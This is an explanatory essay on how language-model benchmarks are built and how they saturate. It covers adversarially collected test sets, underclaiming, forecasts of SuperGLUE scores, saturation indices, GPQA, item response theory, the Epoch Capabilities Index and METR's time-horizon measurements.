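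Kiela and colleagues anticipated much of the criticism. They suggest using several models with different designs to keep the data from depending on one model. They would also test on earlier rounds and good fixed test sets to stop models from losing old skills. They concede that they can't account for future models, calling this "a very valid criticism". The method is also expensive. An example in ANLI, an entailment dataset collected this way, cost about $1, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They hope such datasets will stay useful for longer.

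*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the objection. Bowman is a co-author, so the test was not independent, but its design is thorough. The study used 18 pretrained models, from a tiny one to the largest DeBERTa, and four datasets, two on entailment and two on common sense. Each model served in turn as the reference model for a filter called AFLite. The filter trains many simple classifiers on the reference model's internal representations of the training examples, removes the test items that these classifiers usually get right, and repeats. The team then scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set.

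Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest reference model, where chance was about 33%. The rankings also changed with the choice of reference model. A model tested on a set filtered with its own pretrained version usually fell several places and never rose. The remaining items were also those on which human annotators had agreed least, so filtering made the label problem worse.

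The unstable rankings are weaker evidence than they look. Phang and colleagues point out that when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few answers can reorder the list, and on the common-sense sets the stronger models still tended to score higher. The penalty for the reference model is harder to attribute to chance, which would push some models up. It also appeared in ANLI, where people wrote the examples. In the last two rounds, RoBERTa was the reference model and scored well below chance, while most other models were near chance. But only two of the models Phang and colleagues tested had served as references for human-written sets, too few for a firm conclusion. They also did not examine which language skills filtering removes, so that half of Bowman and Dahl's objection still lacks a direct test.

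The objection applies in part to SuperGLUE, whose designers dropped tasks on which BERT did well. A model could be worse than BERT at recognising paraphrases, for example, without losing points, because the paraphrase tasks were gone. But the designers removed whole tasks and kept the items BERT got right within the remaining ones. BERT still scored 69.0, so a model that merely made different mistakes would have lost points on items BERT got right. The selection probably made BERT's successors look slightly better relative to BERT, but gave developers little reason to make models different for the sake of it.

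The two sides later moved closer. Kiela told Potts and Yu (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that IID testing came from "a bit of an outdated idea", but he also said that ANLI's makers had kept only items that fooled models in its test set partly as a reality check for the field. In slides for a later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman called the method "unfixably broken" for benchmark test sets but promising for training data and for analysing models. By 2023 he told Potts that he really liked Dynabench's error rate, which shows how hard a given model is to fool. His narrower objection, which the evidence supports, was to publishing the collected examples as a fixed test for other models.

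### Few-shot learning

Bowman and Dahl set aside computing costs, data efficiency and few-shot learning, in which a model gets only a handful of labelled examples. They regarded limiting the examples as an artificial handicap, since anyone who wants excellent performance on a task will pay to collect training data.

This part of the paper has held up least well, because developers now mostly give instructions to one general model instead of fine-tuning a separate model for each task. By 2023 Bowman was pointing to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, most of which had no training examples. Without a training set, the test set has nothing to be identically distributed with, so "IID" loses most of its meaning. A model also has less chance to learn a dataset's artifacts or its annotators' habits, which weakens the argument about how models beat people on ambiguous items.

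The four conditions don't depend on fine-tuning. A team that needs no training set can spend more on each test item, and Bowman mentions a recent dataset on which advanced PhD students did nearly all the annotation. In his slides, he also says that smaller test sets are now fine, partly because developers tune a model's settings less. Less tuning reduces one risk, but it doesn't reduce sampling error. A small test set is enough to find large differences between models, but it can't detect a difference of a tenth of a point, however carefully the items are written.

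### Underclaiming

Bowman also thought that researchers were making the opposite mistake to hype, and *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects cases in which papers make current systems sound weaker than they are. In 2017 two researchers fooled reading-comprehension models by adding a distracting sentence to each passage. The best model they studied scored 39 and 50 on their two test sets. By 2019 XLNet scored 69 and 77, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about neural networks in general. Bowman also sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT.

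Adversarial test sets can lead to the same error. A reference model scores zero on a set made only of its own mistakes, however good it is. One could build a similar set for a careful person from the items on which that person disagrees with the majority. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on these sets do not measure ability. He asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model.

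By this standard, Bowman's paper with Dahl could have been more careful. Its evidence that top-ranked systems fail on simple cases comes from studies published in 2019 and 2020, before DeBERTa took the lead on SuperGLUE.

Bowman gives three reasons why underclaiming does harm. Most obviously, researchers waste time on problems they don't have, and the field loses credibility with funders and reporters. A company that can see its system working will also stop listening to researchers who say it doesn't work, even when they warn that it is biased. Finally, a field that plays down its progress will be late to prepare for more capable systems, whose risks he thinks could be catastrophic.

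Some readers of a draft accepted Bowman's examples but doubted his explanation that researchers were overcorrecting for hype. They suggested that authors often disparage existing systems to make their own look better, or copy old descriptions without checking them. Bowman granted that his account was a little too charitable. Potts had a different worry. He gets emails from people who want, for example, to judge job applications with a model trained on film reviews, and he is tempted to tell them flatly that it can't work, even if that understates what another model could do. Bowman replied that he had been writing about how researchers talk to one another, and that in a case like that the honest evidence is damning enough.

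## Forecasts and progress measures after SuperGLUE

### Two forecasts from late 2020

The forecasting site Metaculus (2020) asked what the best SuperGLUE score would be on 14 June 2021, and 71 people answered. They could enter and revise their predictions from 14 December 2020 to 13 February 2021. Their median prediction was 90.46, and the best score on 14 June was 90.4.

The forecast was accurate but took little foresight. When the question opened, the best score was T5's 89.3. Within about three weeks, DeBERTa had passed the human score and reached 90.3, and forecasters then had more than a month to adjust. By the time the question closed, only four months remained. The top score couldn't fall and had almost no room to rise. Even by October 2022, it had only reached 91.3. Copying the top score from the leaderboard in February would have given an error of 0.1 points, compared with the forecasters'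 0.06. One answer on SuperGLUE's pronoun task would change the score by more than that difference. Asking forecasters in mid-2019 when models would pass the human score would have been a much better test.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to forecast further ahead, estimating how much more computation a model like GPT-3 would need to approach the best possible performance on SuperGLUE and ten other categories of benchmark. GPT-3 was given a few examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned, so it still had much room to improve on tests where fine-tuned models had little left to gain.

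Finnveden plotted scores against loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), rather than against model size. OpenAI had trained eight models of different sizes, all on 300 billion tokens. The small models needed far less text than that, so a plot against size would have underestimated the gains from scale. He rescaled each score so that guessing counted as zero and his estimate of the best possible result as one, usually putting that maximum about 5% above the human score. He then fitted straight lines and S-curves, and used OpenAI's published relationship between loss, model size and data to estimate how much computation each loss would require. He preferred the S-curves as a median guess, since progress probably slows near the maximum.

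Finnveden drew a separate curve for SuperGLUE but stated his conclusions for all the categories together. He estimated that near-maximum scores would take at least 1,000 times more computation, costing about $1 billion in 2020 prices. He thought such scores were more likely than not with 100,000 to a million times more computation. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, but he expected better methods and cheaper chips to reduce the cost to $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

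In the comments, a language-processing researcher objected mainly to Finnveden's hope of using the curves to predict when AI would transform the economy. The researcher argued that where annotators often disagree, a human-level score mainly shows that the people were unreliable. T5 was already close to that level and had not transformed anything. Finnveden replied that many useful services tolerate an error rate of 0.1% to 1%, and that benchmarks contain unusually hard and ambiguous items, so 90% on them might correspond to at least 99% in ordinary use. For SuperGLUE, the objection seems stronger than the reply, because some labels in MultiRC contradict one another, and a high score on contradictory labels is weak evidence of reliability elsewhere.

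The curves themselves matched later results fairly well. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden added Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. It scored above trend on SuperGLUE, on trend for common sense and reading comprehension, and below trend on pronouns, question answering and sentence completion. The average was on trend. Finnveden pointed out that two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the old curve, so the result was arguably a little disappointing. PaLM was also a mild test because, by the usual rule (six operations per parameter per token), it used only about eight times as much computation as GPT-3. That is less than one factor of ten, while the projection covered three to six. GPT-4 was also on trend in 2023, but only on an average of four benchmarks, none from SuperGLUE.

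The research institute Epoch AI found a similar pattern in a larger sample. Its *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covers 36 model sizes and a 100,000-fold range of computation, with scores from BIG-bench and from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. Overall performance rose fairly smoothly with computation, along an S-curve. Averages over many tests therefore seem reasonably predictable from computation, but PaLM's results show that a single category can deviate from its curve.

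### How many benchmarks are saturated

An S-curve flattens near the top, where a benchmark stops being useful for forecasting or comparing models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed level. They applied this definition to 60 text benchmarks, many taken from the reports AI companies publish with new models.

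Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores with the noise in that gap:

index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *m*)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores as fractions, and *m* is the effective number of test items. An index near 1 means the gap between the scores is tiny compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

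The result depends heavily on *m*. Ordinarily *m* would be the number of items in the test, but the study uses the square root of that number so that a few enormous test sets don't dominate the results. The choice makes a large difference for BoolQ, SuperGLUE's yes-or-no task, which has 3,245 items. Declerck and colleagues list BoolQ scores from 90.5 to 92.4 for the five systems that led SuperGLUE in 2023.

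| How BoolQ's items count | Effective items | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (the study's default) | 57 | 5.2 points | 0.36 | 0.88 | High |
| Every item in full | 3,245 | 0.7 points | 2.74 | 0.0006 | Very low |

The second row is more accurate. Its gap of 2.74 standard errors is significant by the usual test, and even this row probably overstates the noise, because the formula assumes each system answered a different sample of questions. BoolQ could therefore still distinguish the best of these systems from the worst, though the default index classes it as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues checked their choice and found that counting every item leaves the benchmarks in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stay in the same band. Counting more items can only lower the index, so the figure of 29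 could only fall.

The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it takes the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models all stuck near 30% would count as highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

The study found less saturation in benchmarks with larger test sets, which supports Bowman and Dahl's condition on statistical power. This result is partly due to how the index is calculated, since a larger test set gets a lower index for the same scores. The evidence on the condition on labels is weaker. The 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems were more saturated, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average against 30.9 for the others. The study did not test validity or social bias.

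Private test data made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study can't rule out a benefit. SuperGLUE is better evidence that private test labels are not enough to prevent saturation, since it had them and models reached the ceiling anyway. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, so the comparison is hard to interpret. Age by itself had a modest effect that was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years.

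### Small, hard and written by experts

In 2023, an NYU group including Bowman released GPQA, a small test written by experts. The group designed its graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions so that a web search would not give away the answers. In one, the model gets the lifetimes of two quantum states and must pick the energy difference that would let a physicist tell them apart. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, PhD-level experts scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored 34% even with web access.

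Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), these are questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. This selection rule makes the set hard without tying it to the mistakes of a particular model, so it avoids Bowman and Dahl's main objection to adversarial filtering. But it complicates the human baseline, because choosing questions that experts got right will inflate experts' scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the experts' score on Diamond as 81.2%.

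GPQA initially left models plenty of room to improve. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-3.5 scored 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the first GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 50.3%. OpenAI's o3 passed the expert baseline in late 2024 with 87.7%, about 13 months after GPQA's release. Models had taken about as long to pass GLUE's human baseline. On SuperGLUE, scores levelled off at nearly the same time as a model passed the human baseline, but GPQA scores kept rising for more than a year after a model had passed the experts.

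By 1 September 2026 the top GPQA Diamond score in Vals AI's ranking was 95.5% and the fifth was 93.9%, a difference of three questions. The saturation index is 0.97 with the default setting and 0.64 with every item counted. Unlike BoolQ, GPQA Diamond can't separate the top five models under either setting, because the gap is well within the noise. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

GPQA is hard because experts wrote its questions, and 198 questions were plenty while models were tens of points apart. Bowman's later view that small test sets are fine holds for that period, but 198 questions are too few to separate the top models. Even with ten times as many equally hard questions, the gap between first and fifth place would be just over two standard errors, barely enough to tell them apart.

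Humanity's Last Exam is an attempt at a larger test of this kind, with 2,500 questions from many academic fields. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors explain that models had passed 90% on popular tests such as MMLU. The organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, so the selection process created part of the initial headroom, as with SuperGLUE. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% within a year. At 38.3%, the standard error on 2,500 questions is about one point, so the exam could still distinguish models a few points apart.

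### Measuring past the ceiling of one test

Even a large, hard test eventually runs out of questions that the best models get wrong. One way around this is to put many tests on a common scale, so that a new test can take over where an old one stops. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for school and university exams, does this by estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the version that Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, used at NYU with Bowman, the chance of a correct answer is:

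*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the chance that a very weak model guesses right, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. If a question has four options, so that *c* is 0.25, and *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly 63% of the time. Two more units of ability raise this to 91%, but the next two add only eight points. A question that is much too easy for two models therefore provides almost no information about which is better.

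Vania and colleagues fitted this curve to the answers of 18 models, each at five stages of training, on 29 datasets. They measured how steep each question's curve was at the ability level of the best model, ALBERT-XXL. A steep curve there means that the question can still be used to measure improvement. Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO, which test reading and common sense, had the most such questions. SNLI and MNLI, two entailment datasets that Bowman had helped to build, were largely saturated. So was SuperGLUE's CB, though the team had only 28 test items for it.

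They also compared this measure with the gap between human and RoBERTa scores on the 22 datasets that had a human score. The correlation was only 0.21, so a large gap is a poor guide to whether a test can still distinguish between strong models, perhaps because some of the gap comes from bad labels and a more capable model would not close that part.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, launched in October 2025, applies a simpler version of the idea to whole benchmarks. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each model a single capability score. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. Epoch set the arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In late 2025, Epoch estimated that the best models' scores had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly twice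 the earlier rate.

The index's main weakness is the assumption that all the benchmarks measure one underlying ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at reading gets an intermediate score that depends on how many mathematics tests Epoch included. The index also needs a steady supply of tests that the newest models haven't saturated.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* argues that the old design for such tests is obsolete. That design combined text-only questions, easy grading, short tasks and a clear advantage for human experts, and the essay suggests relaxing one of these features at a time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already begun using longer tasks. It pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate against the human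 time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This method is close to item response theory, but it uses human working time in place of an estimated difficulty, so the result is in minutes or hours, which people can interpret.

METR's first study, in March 2025, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough for the model to fail consistently, and METR described the set as nearly saturated. Adding tasks is slow and expensive because someone has to pay people to complete each one to measure how long it takes.
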